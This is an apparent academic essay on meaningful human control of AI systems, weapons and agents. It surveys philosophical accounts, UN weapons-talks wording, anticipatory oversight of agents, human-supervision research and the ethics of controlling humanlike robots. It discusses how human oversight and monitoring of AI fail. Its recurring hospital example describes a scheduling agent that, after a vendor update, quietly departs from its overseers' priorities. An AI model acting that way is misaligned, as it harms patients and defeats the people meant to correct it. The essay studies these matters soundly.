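Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track relevant human reasons, but they do not say whose. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even when its passenger is late, so the legislators' reasons count for more than the passenger's. This is sensible, but it makes the account depend on a moral judgement, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. A surgeon and an accountant could agree on everything the scheduling agent does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

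Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reason" is ambiguous too. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. She has a motivating reason, but if it is going to stay dry, she has no normative reason to take it. Several earlier writers had told designers to make systems follow users' intentions and plans, which count as motivating reasons.

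Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, and he bases his argument on guidance control. An addict who takes a drug has a strong desire for it and a true belief that taking it will satisfy the desire. She acts on her motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. So if meaningful human control rests on the same theory, a system must track good reasons, whether or not anybody holds them.

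That seems right, but good reasons bring a difficulty of their own. Veluwenkamp sets it out like this:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Its defenders use tracking to do this: the responsible people are those whose reasons the system tracks.
3. If every reason is a reason for everybody, tracking cannot single anybody out.
4. So the account conflicts with moral theories on which every reason is a reason for everybody.

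Under classical utilitarianism, reasons to act don't belong to anyone in particular. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, the reason is mine. But if I should visit her because it would produce happiness, anyone whose visit would produce as much happiness has the same reason. Likewise, the pain of a ruptured gallbladder gives the manager, the directors and the vendor the same reason to prevent it. An agent that tracked this reason would be better for it, but nobody could tell from that who was responsible for the agent.

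Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account can deny that reasons are shared in this way, which would rule out a popular family of moral theories. They can go back to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theory of guidance control. The third option, which he prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that. I see few drawbacks to his proposal, since we could still use tracking to judge whether the machine behaves as it should, and use tracing to determine which people have to answer for it.

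#### Control in the service of bad ends

The demand for good reasons seems to conflict with an example in the original account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. They count this weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong, and because she is clearly culpable. In their view, such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

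The commander's criminal purpose need not reduce her control of the weapon, and it would be strange if it did. The weapon appears to fail if tracking requires good reasons, but guidance control is a capacity, and people who have it often act badly. A thief who could have responded to the reasons against stealing has it. The commander could have recognised the reasons against the attack and left the weapon in its store. She and the weapon together could therefore respond to good reasons, at least until she launched it, even though the weapon could not do so alone.

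### Control when nobody is steering

A system can meet both conditions even when nobody present is steering it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control does not have to be close to its effects in space or time. Their position on weapons falls between two others. Peter Asaro and others require a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires.

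"Control" may no longer be the right word when a weapon is left to itself. Of the five aspects of control that Nyholm lists, alignment and understanding may be present without monitoring or intervention. The weapon's good behaviour could then be luck. The defence is that tracking rules this out, because the weapon would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different, much as drivers respond to a delivery company's bonus even when nobody is watching them.

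That defence works only as long as the machine can respond to changing events. Suppose a commander launches a missile at an empty building, and children then walk in. If the missile cannot detect them and nobody can call it back, it does not track the reason that now matters most, however careful the planning was. The account therefore requires some protection against changes after the last human decision, though it does not require a human to watch every weapon. A person might be able to intervene, or the machine might detect the change. If neither is possible, the commander has to choose a time and place in which very little can change. "Control" seems a reasonable word for an arrangement that meets this requirement, though it describes the whole arrangement and does not imply that anyone is controlling the weapon when it fires.

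The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that some weapons are permissible even though no human oversees them while they operate. His claim is easiest to accept for a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea. The missiles arrive within seconds, hardly anything else in the area moves like them, and a sailor who had to approve each shot would probably do so too late. It is much harder to accept for a weapon that spends hours searching a city for fighters, because civilians move about, fighters surrender, and a decision that was right in the morning may be wrong by noon. Someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill a person would reject the weapon in the city even if it made no mistakes, but that objection has less force against a gun aimed at missiles.

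### "Control" and "judgment" in the weapons talks

Diplomats have had much the same argument, often about the order of three or four words. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the phrase was ambiguous from the start. The group used it both as a standard for using weapons, by asking Britain to commit to such control over individual attacks, and as a test for banning them, by asking Britain not to develop systems that could attack without it. One contributor later explained that the phrase meant processes and rules, not physical control.

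By 2014 the phrase "meaningful human control" had reached the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States objected that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". It prefers to speak of human judgment, and says no single level of judgment suits every context because computers do some things better than people.

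Judgment takes place in a person, while control also requires that the judgment affect what the weapon does. An officer can judge a target perfectly and still launch a weapon that hits something else. A person can also have firm control of a weapon and use it with terrible judgment, as the commander in the unlawful attack does.

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General reported what states thought humans would need to retain:

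- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings
- the ability to exercise judgment as far as the laws of war require
- the ability to limit tasks and targets
- the ability to limit how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates
- the ability to change its mission
- the ability to interrupt it or switch it off.

Much of this matches Nyholm's aspects of control. But as the Lieber Institute essay notes, some munitions cannot return once launched. They would fail the last item, although it is fairly easy to say who is accountable for the launch.

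By 2025 the chair of the group of government experts was using a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that he asked states whether people could exercise this judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records that early in 2026 he moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

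At the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, he proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the older wording could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon's operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that the law may require. Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the older wording but could accept the new one. Canada would accept it only if the text still described the role of humans in deciding how much control an attack needed. Panama also wanted the text to include human control so that courts could establish who was responsible for a war crime.

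Another proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that air defence has only seconds to act, and that constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position close to that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. It said that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. To control the effects, people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The ICRC wanted to rule out weapons that make this too difficult and to place binding limits on the others.

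The final report kept the new word order, "control and human judgment". On the last day, Turkey stated its understanding that references to this phrase set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. The experts adopted the report by consensus that night. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report for affirming that compliance with international law requires "human control and judgment", but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. That paraphrase puts "human" back in front of "control", which Israel had wanted to avoid. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of how the report describes these weapons, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", a question that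 also applies to the wording on control.

In November the convention's members met in Geneva to review the treaty. With three days to go, the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, and Jurist reported that opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it will be binding.

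### Oversight before an AI agent acts

Even in office work, an AI agent can take so many small steps that approving each one would defeat the purpose of having it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends meaningful human control to such agents. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent answers messages and arranges meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group head would be unhappy with this pattern, which no single refusal reveals.

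Baum and colleagues explain the failure with a distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as the reason to brake now or to decline this meeting. Distal reasons are broader and further from the action, such as a plan to get home safely or a supervisor's commitment to her students. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still fail to respond to its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

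A human assistant would pick up many of the distal reasons from training and conversation. An AI agent cannot be relied on to do so, so Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write those reasons down before the agent starts. The resulting document, which they call a normative agenda, sets out the work's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. The person in charge then lets the agent work, inspects what it did over many actions, and revises the agenda. These revisions matter as much as the first draft because nobody can foresee every case.

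This places three demands on the technology. The agenda must be able to express reasons that have exceptions, not only a closed list of rules. A human must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, which would be impossible if the record consisted of a million machine-readable explanations. Revisions to the agenda must reach the agent quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues conclude that if present systems cannot meet these demands, people should postpone high-risk uses rather than lower the standard.

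The agenda also gives Baum and colleagues a reply to Veluwenkamp. Anyone may have a reason to care about students' education, but the head of the group has that reason as part of her role, because she supervises them. Tracking can then help to show who is responsible after all. The reply works well for one person with a clear role, and Baum and colleagues accept that it limits the account to such cases. It would help less at the hospital, because surgeons, managers and directors all have roles that require them to protect urgent patients.

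When harm occurs despite a good agenda, the person in charge is answerable but not to blame, much as Kiener argued about the lorry driver. Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that the person in charge had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and used it by writing and revising the agenda. If the technology failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the provider is answerable. Both may be answerable, in which case each owes a full answer.

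The hospital directors' written priorities were the start of an agenda. A fuller agenda could also have required the agent to hand back any case it found unusual. The vendor's update stopped the agent from following the priorities, and the hospital lacked the inspection that might have revealed the change. Monthly totals could not show the problem in time, but if someone had sorted each week's postponements by diagnosis and stated reason, they might have noticed the growing number attributed to "theatre efficiency" before the gallbladder ruptured.

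Baum and colleagues do not claim to have solved the hospital's case. They leave aside deployments where an organisation acts as the person in charge or where several people share oversight. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if people fill in the forms without reading what the agent did. Their method needs people to review the agent's work regularly and think about what they find, and a hospital that bought an agent to save staff time may be reluctant to pay for that.

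## What human supervisors can and cannot do

Long before there were AI agents, psychologists and engineers studied people who check a machine's work, mostly in industrial plants, aircraft and cars. Their findings show how well the people in charge notice and correct a machine's mistakes, so we can use them to test whether "control" accurately describes how humans relate to AI.

### The ironies of automation

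Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the job is so hard. She was writing about plants in which computers ran the process and operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers often automated a plant because they considered its operators unreliable, she observed, and then left those operators every task that the designers could not work out how to automate. The trouble builds up in steps:

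1. The machine takes over the easy, frequent work.
2. The operators' skills fade without practice. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a rusty one overshoots, corrects, and cannot tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy handling.
3. The operators lose track of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An alarm gives nobody time for that.
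4. The machine hands over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

Improving the machine can make this worse. Suppose one in a thousand of the hospital agent's schedule changes is harmful. At sixty changes a day, the manager sees a harmful one about every 17 days. If the vendor makes the agent ten times safer, the manager sees one about every five and a half months, after about ten thousand harmless ones. Patients are better off, but the manager is less prepared for a harmful change. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

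She also worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by doing the work by hand, which their successors would never have. Skill may fade much faster than that. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 examinations that doctors did without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so another change at the centres may explain the fall, but the doctors were experienced, and Bainbridge's account predicts such a fall.

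Monitoring an automatic system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control.

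Bainbridge's most serious charge is that the human monitor has "an impossible task". An organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator cannot follow each decision at the computer's speed, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The charge is too strong where people can judge a result they could not produce, as Aristotle's master could judge his dinner. But it fits the hospital manager rather well, because a one-line reason cannot show how the agent weighed a fortnight's patients against one another.

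### Drivers who watch the car drive

Driver-assistance systems have since put ordinary motorists in the operator's position. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in the first half of 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. Autopilot, the older system, steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead on motorways. FSD Beta, then unfinished, extended automated driving to city streets. Both require constant supervision by the driver. All the drivers had Autopilot, and 82% also had FSD Beta.

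Forty-six drivers talked about complacency with Autopilot, which meant taking their eyes off the road. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Twenty-one mentioned driving hands-free, in some cases with a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands, and 15 mentioned letting their minds wander or nodding off. Nineteen said they had lost driving skills or now felt uncomfortable in an ordinary car. Coeckelbergh expects this loss of know-how in masters who leave the work to machines.

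FSD Beta had the opposite effect. Drivers compared using it to babysitting, and one reported 43 interventions on an 11-mile round trip to work. Twenty-five drivers said it made driving more work and 19 said it made driving more stressful, but they supervised it better than the more reliable system because they had to keep watching. Deliberately making a system less reliable is not a workable way to keep people alert, however. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often for this purpose.

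These figures are counts of the drivers who brought a subject up, so they don't measure how common the behaviour is. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through online communities, many of them for Tesla owners, and 91% of the drivers were men. Forty-seven drivers also said that Autopilot made them more aware of the traffic around them, because they no longer had to think about staying in lane. Both effects are believable, even in the same person, because a driver with attention to spare can give it to the traffic or to a laptop.

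### Feeling in control

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched 99 of the same interviews for passages in which drivers linked a manoeuvre to feeling safe or to trusting the car. They then applied the idea of tracking by judging whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The car had failed to do this in all 37 mentions of feeling unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe, including 7 of the 26 about braking.

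Some of these drivers felt safe because they could step in. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking, and this ability to intervene is a real part of control. Another driver also felt safe but had started to defer to the car, and was impressed when it moved into a lane that looked no faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared how far drivers felt in control with how they behaved. Twenty-four people from the student and research community in Delft used a driving simulator, on a country road with slower traffic to overtake. Each person did eight drives with automated steering. In four, the driver and the car both applied force to the steering wheel all the time, which engineers call haptic shared control. In the other four,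 the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely, which they call traded control. On every drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. Afterwards the drivers rated how far they had felt in control, from 1 to 10.

George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.01). Drivers gave shared control higher ratings and also reacted faster with it, which counts against complacency as the explanation. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction takes a bigger pull on the wheel, which feels more like control.

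That was one of fifteen predictions about how ratings relate to behaviour, so one surprising result is weak evidence. Only one prediction held up. Drivers felt more understood by the car the less they and the car pushed against each other, even though the car was following a recorded path and never adapted to anyone. George and colleagues warn that drivers may report feeling in control when they have little power over the outcome. Employers should therefore not rely on asking supervisors whether they control a system.

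### Choosing from a list of targets

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz considers people who see mostly what a machine has picked out for them. One example is ATLAS, an American programme for ground vehicles that aims to find and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. The system shows the operator a list of "objects of interest", and the operator decides whether to fire. Project Maven does something similar with drone images.

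The human formally keeps the decision that matters, but Schwarz argues that such systems make it very hard to exercise guidance control, which on her reading also requires knowing enough to foresee what may follow. People who work fast with computers tend to reason automatically, so they pass over doubts and do not ask what evidence is missing. They also tend to accept what the computer proposes, a habit known as automation bias, and they cannot see how it arrived at its suggestion. Because armies buy these systems for speed, there is little time to reconsider.

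Schwarz worries about more than mistakes. A soldier may spare an enemy out of pity, even when every military reason is against it, and she thinks only a human with a history of relations with other humans can do this. Someone working quickly through a list of targets has little opportunity to do so.

Schwarz takes most of her evidence from general research on people and computers, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to trained targeting crews. A tank crew under fire has little time for reflection even without ATLAS, and a system that found threats sooner could give them a few more seconds to think, if their commanders let them use the time that way. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a shorter essay for a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Schwarz grants that training and experience with a particular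 system might overcome automatic reasoning, but she doubts that people can understand an AI system well enough to know when it is failing.

### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who misses a fault may also get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for what an automated system did, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

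One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They did make errors, so blaming them is not simply false, but Bainbridge would expect those errors from people who rarely fly by hand and take over only when something is wrong.

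Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible for what machines do. Elish describes the opposite injustice, in which somebody is held responsible too easily. People may even accept that responsibility. The drivers in George and colleagues' simulator rated their own responsibility highly with both kinds of steering, apparently because the experimenters had told them they were responsible. Tesla told FSD Beta drivers much the same, and warned them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

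Still, some operators deserve the blame they get, such as a driver who chooses to stop supervising by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. The hospital manager made no such choice, and would be a moral crumple zone if the directors answered the family's complaint by pointing out that the manager had approved the list.

### Laws that require oversight

Legislators often respond to worries about automation by requiring a human overseer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, schools and the police use. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be in a position to:

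- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

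None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, such as lifts. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

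Article 14 covers most of Nyholm's aspects of control. Its weakest item is awareness of automation bias, because being aware of a temptation does not remove it. Several of the drivers in Nordhoff and colleagues' study said they knew they should not look away from the road, but did so anyway. Article 14 also sets no test of how many faults overseers catch.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of these algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people cannot do what most of the policies expect, which is to spot an algorithm's errors and overrule it at the right moments. The policies may then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shifts responsibility to front-line staff. Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, produce evidence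 that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

The AI Act is less exposed to this than a law that relies on oversight alone, because Article 14 is meant for risks that persist after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Green's demand for evidence would still be a useful addition.

### Whether better design would help

Defenders of control can reply that these failures come from poor design and training. Some auditors sign accounts they have barely read, but people don't generally conclude that companies should give up auditing. On this view, supervisors with the right information, enough time and regular practice would control their machines, and control remains the right goal.

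Some evidence supports keeping people involved in control. In the Delft simulator, the same people faced the same fault with two kinds of steering, and with shared control they reacted faster and kept farther from the motorcyclist. Both designs were simple versions, but the result fits Bainbridge's account, since people who never stop steering have less to catch up on. She proposed similar remedies, including a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously. Where people have to monitor a computer's decisions, she also wanted the computer to use methods and a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

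A large Swedish trial of breast screening also counts in human supervisors' favour. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on about 106,000 women, half of whom had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. For the other half, an AI system rated each scan for risk. One radiologist still read every scan, which kept the radiologists in practice, and a second read only those with the highest scores. With the AI, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial did not measure how often they caught the AI's mistakes.

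A well-designed procedure can help supervisors even when they cannot check the facts. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. When two AI models that had the text argued for opposite answers, the people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This weakens Bainbridge's claim that the monitor's task is impossible, at least for questions with a definite answer and a text the models can quote.

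*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that a software reviewer may look ineffective only because the interface hides the evidence. It also distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. The hospital manager has an effective gate but too little evidence to judge by.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since then, so having a person check each decision may now worsen results more often than it improves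 them. Better screens or more training might change that in some cases, but the underlying difficulty is the one Bainbridge saw, that the person doing the checking has less knowledge to draw on than the system does.

Training is also limited, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to procedures and design. Engineers use these, along with training, to make human performance less variable, but few of these measures would work if people did not keep adapting them to circumstances. If a hospital reduced the manager's job to a checklist, for example, the manager might miss a bad postponement that would otherwise have seemed suspicious.

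The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, since anyone can blame any failure on inadequate design. To avoid this, its defenders should say what success would look like and measure it. They could follow airport security, where software adds images of weapons to some of the X-rays that screeners see, then immediately identifies each one as a test. Managers learn how many the screeners miss without making them distrust the machine. The hospital could add three harmful postponements to the manager's list each week, withdraw them before they took effect, and count how many the manager vetoed. If the manager caught most of them, it would be fair to say the manager controls the agent in this respect. If not, the hospital could try fuller reasons, a shorter list or a later deadline, and count again.

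Some systems act too fast for a person to step in. Bainbridge thought that these need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. People can still control that decision, but it is made by whoever commissions the system, long before an operator has anything to watch.

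## When controlling another is wrong

The plant operators and drivers of the last section would have been better off with more control over their machines. But people also object to some kinds of control because the control is effective. A husband's control over what his wife wears and whom she meets is no better for being effective. Nyholm thinks that writers on AI have neglected this, because they usually value control for keeping people safe and see losing it as dangerous. His "new control problem" is to work out when complete control of a robot or AI system is clearly good, and when there is something wrong with wanting it. He thinks the answer depends on who is controlling whom or what.

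### Controlling oneself through a machine

Many philosophers have valued self-control for its own sake. The Stoics can be read this way, Immanuel Kant counted it as part of a person's "inner worth" (though only alongside a good will), and Jeremy Waldron makes it an aspect of human dignity. People also admire the gymnast Simone Biles for controlling her body without asking what the control is for. Nyholm extends the thought to AI:

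1. Self-control is good in itself, or part of something that is.
2. People who pursue their own goals by means of an AI system can be acting through it, so that its agency extends theirs.
3. Controlling one's own agency, extensions included, is a form of self-control.
4. So controlling such a system can be good in itself, as well as safe.

For the second premise, he draws on Elena Popa, who argues that the goals of AI systems are really human goals, and on José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, who treat some AI systems as parts of their users' minds. He thinks the argument also applies to groups. A military unit shows self-control as a unit if it keeps control of its AI weapons, and shows a vice if it loses control of them.

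This explains why losing control of one's own software can be shameful as well as risky. Someone whose AI agent sends a hundred rambling emails in their name has reason to be embarrassed even if the emails do no harm. But the argument holds only while the system pursues its user's goals. The hospital's scheduling agent extended the directors' agency until the vendor's update, when it began to favour something they had not chosen. A chatbot that a company has trained to keep people talking serves the company. A user who closes it at midnight shows self-control over a habit, and the chatbot is more like the temptation they are resisting than a part of themselves.

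The third premise also uses "self-control" too broadly, since the word usually means resisting an impulse. A manager exercises self-control when she dictates an angry reply and then stops her agent from sending it, but she is only fixing a tool when she corrects the agent's spelling of a client's name.

### Controlling something like a person

Nyholm's other argument leads in the opposite direction:

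1. It is bad in itself for one person to control another completely, as a slaveholder does.
2. An AI system might be a person, or might represent one.
3. If it is a person, controlling it completely wrongs it.
4. If it only represents a person, wanting to control it completely represents something bad, and this makes the wish objectionable even though it does the machine no wrong.

He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he relies mostly on the fourth step. His example is the Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk presented in August 2021. Musk said it would be friendly, weak enough for people to overpower and slow enough for them to outrun. These precautions are sensible for a machine, but it would be unpleasant to advertise a human housekeeper in the same terms.

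Humanlike robots therefore create a dilemma, because losing control of one might be dangerous, but keeping complete control would represent one person dominating another. Nyholm advises against building such robots without a strong reason. There may be such a reason for Kaspar, a robot that therapists use in experimental treatment for autistic children, because the therapy may depend on its human form. If people do build a humanlike robot, Nyholm suggests controlling it in a way that shows some distaste, or at least acknowledges that controlling a real person like this would be wrong.

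Safety seldom requires complete control, which makes the dilemma less severe. People control one another within limits all the time. A head chef can tell a cook what to make and send back the dish, but has no say in the cook's religion. If a humanlike robot swung a pan at a customer and somebody grabbed its arm, this would represent people restraining a violent cook, which few people would object to. Switching the robot off permanently is harder to excuse in this way, because it would represent killing the cook.

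#### What a command expresses

A robot's likeness to a person probably does not by itself make controlling it objectionable, either. It matters what people do with the likeness and what that act means in their culture. Audiences see no contempt in a puppeteer's complete control over a figure that represents a person, but a crowd that burns an effigy does express contempt. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that sex with a robot that seems not to consent represents rape, even if the robot has no mind. This is persuasive because the scene depicts a wrong. Asking a humanlike robot to vacuum depicts an ordinary request to a paid cleaner. It would be different if the manufacturer had built the robot to grovel, or had given its servant models the features of a people who were once enslaved.

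A related worry is that controlling robots could get people into the habit of treating each other badly. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, quotes Kant's view that a man who shoots his dog once it is too old to work damages his own humanity, because cruelty to animals makes people hard towards each other. Unlike the symbolic claim, psychologists could test this one by studying people who bully machines. But Petersen points out that it is hardly cruel to let a robot do laundry if it enjoys laundry. He adds that a robot shaped like a large laundry bin would be unlikely to teach its owner to expect servility from humans.

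Changing the shape of a mindless machine would therefore remove much of the problem, but not all of it. In 2022, Nyholm expected computer programs to be among the easiest systems to regard as extensions of their users. Since then, talking with AI models has become ordinary, and the models apologise, give thanks and say "I" despite having no body. To make them less like people, developers would have to change how the models talk, and many users would like them less.

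Nyholm also considers robotic copies of real people. The engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro built one of himself, and his control over it seems harmless. Most people would be disturbed to learn that a stranger owned a robotic copy of them and could make it do anything. This discomfort is reasonable, but it seems to come from people's claim over the use of their own likeness, which doesn't arise when a robot resembles no particular person.

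If a machine had interests of its own, changing its appearance could lead people to treat it worse. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI system should provoke reactions that match its real moral standing, meaning whether and how far people can wrong it. So a mindless vacuum cleaner should look like a vacuum cleaner, but a machine that can suffer should not look like a laundry bin, because its owner would then feel no qualms about hurting it.

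### Machines that people could wrong

Schwitzgebel and Garza's case for taking this possibility seriously is short. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way. So some possible AI systems would deserve as much consideration as humans do. The argument does not specify which differences are relevant, so it suits people who care most about suffering as well as people who care most about rational choice. Those who think that only living bodies can be conscious will reject the second premise. (Others ground moral standing in how people relate to a machine.)

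The argument is about possible machines, and in practice it is hard to recognise one. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, imagine a fire that threatens five people and six robots. Rescuers who treat the robots as persons may let five people die to save machines that feel nothing, but if they treat the robots as things, they may abandon six beings who matter as much as anyone. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend that nobody build AI systems when it is unclear whether those systems deserve humanlike consideration.

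*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes following this advice by deliberately building AI that is not conscious. Developers could then retire old models, reset memories and run stress tests with fewer moral concerns. But the proposal requires a reliable theory of consciousness, and current theories range from the view that even subatomic particles are slightly conscious to the view that, on Earth, only sophisticated humans are. A company that relied on the wrong theory could build a conscious machine and feel entitled to do anything to it.

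### Willing servants

Petersen thinks it is permissible to build a machine that clearly has moral standing and loves to serve. He accepts that enslaving any person is wrong, whatever the person is made of, but he takes slavery to require work against the slave's will, and engineers could design a robot that wants to do the work. Humans bred retrievers to love fetching, and calling it unethical to throw the stick for them would be odd. A much cleverer retriever could still love fetching. Similarly, a robot might take intense pleasure in the smell of clean laundry, which is no more arbitrary than the human pleasure in drinking tea.

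The usual objection is that engineering humans to be happy servants would be horrifying, as it is in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, so engineering robots for this must be wrong too. Petersen shares the reaction to the human case, but argues that the main ethical theories either cannot explain it or explain it in a way that does not apply to robots:

- A follower of Kant asks whether the servant can choose its own ends. If it can, letting it pursue clean laundry respects its choice. If it cannot, it is in the same position as a washing machine.
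- A follower of Aristotle may say that engineering diverts humans from their natural function. Robots have no function except the one their designers give them.
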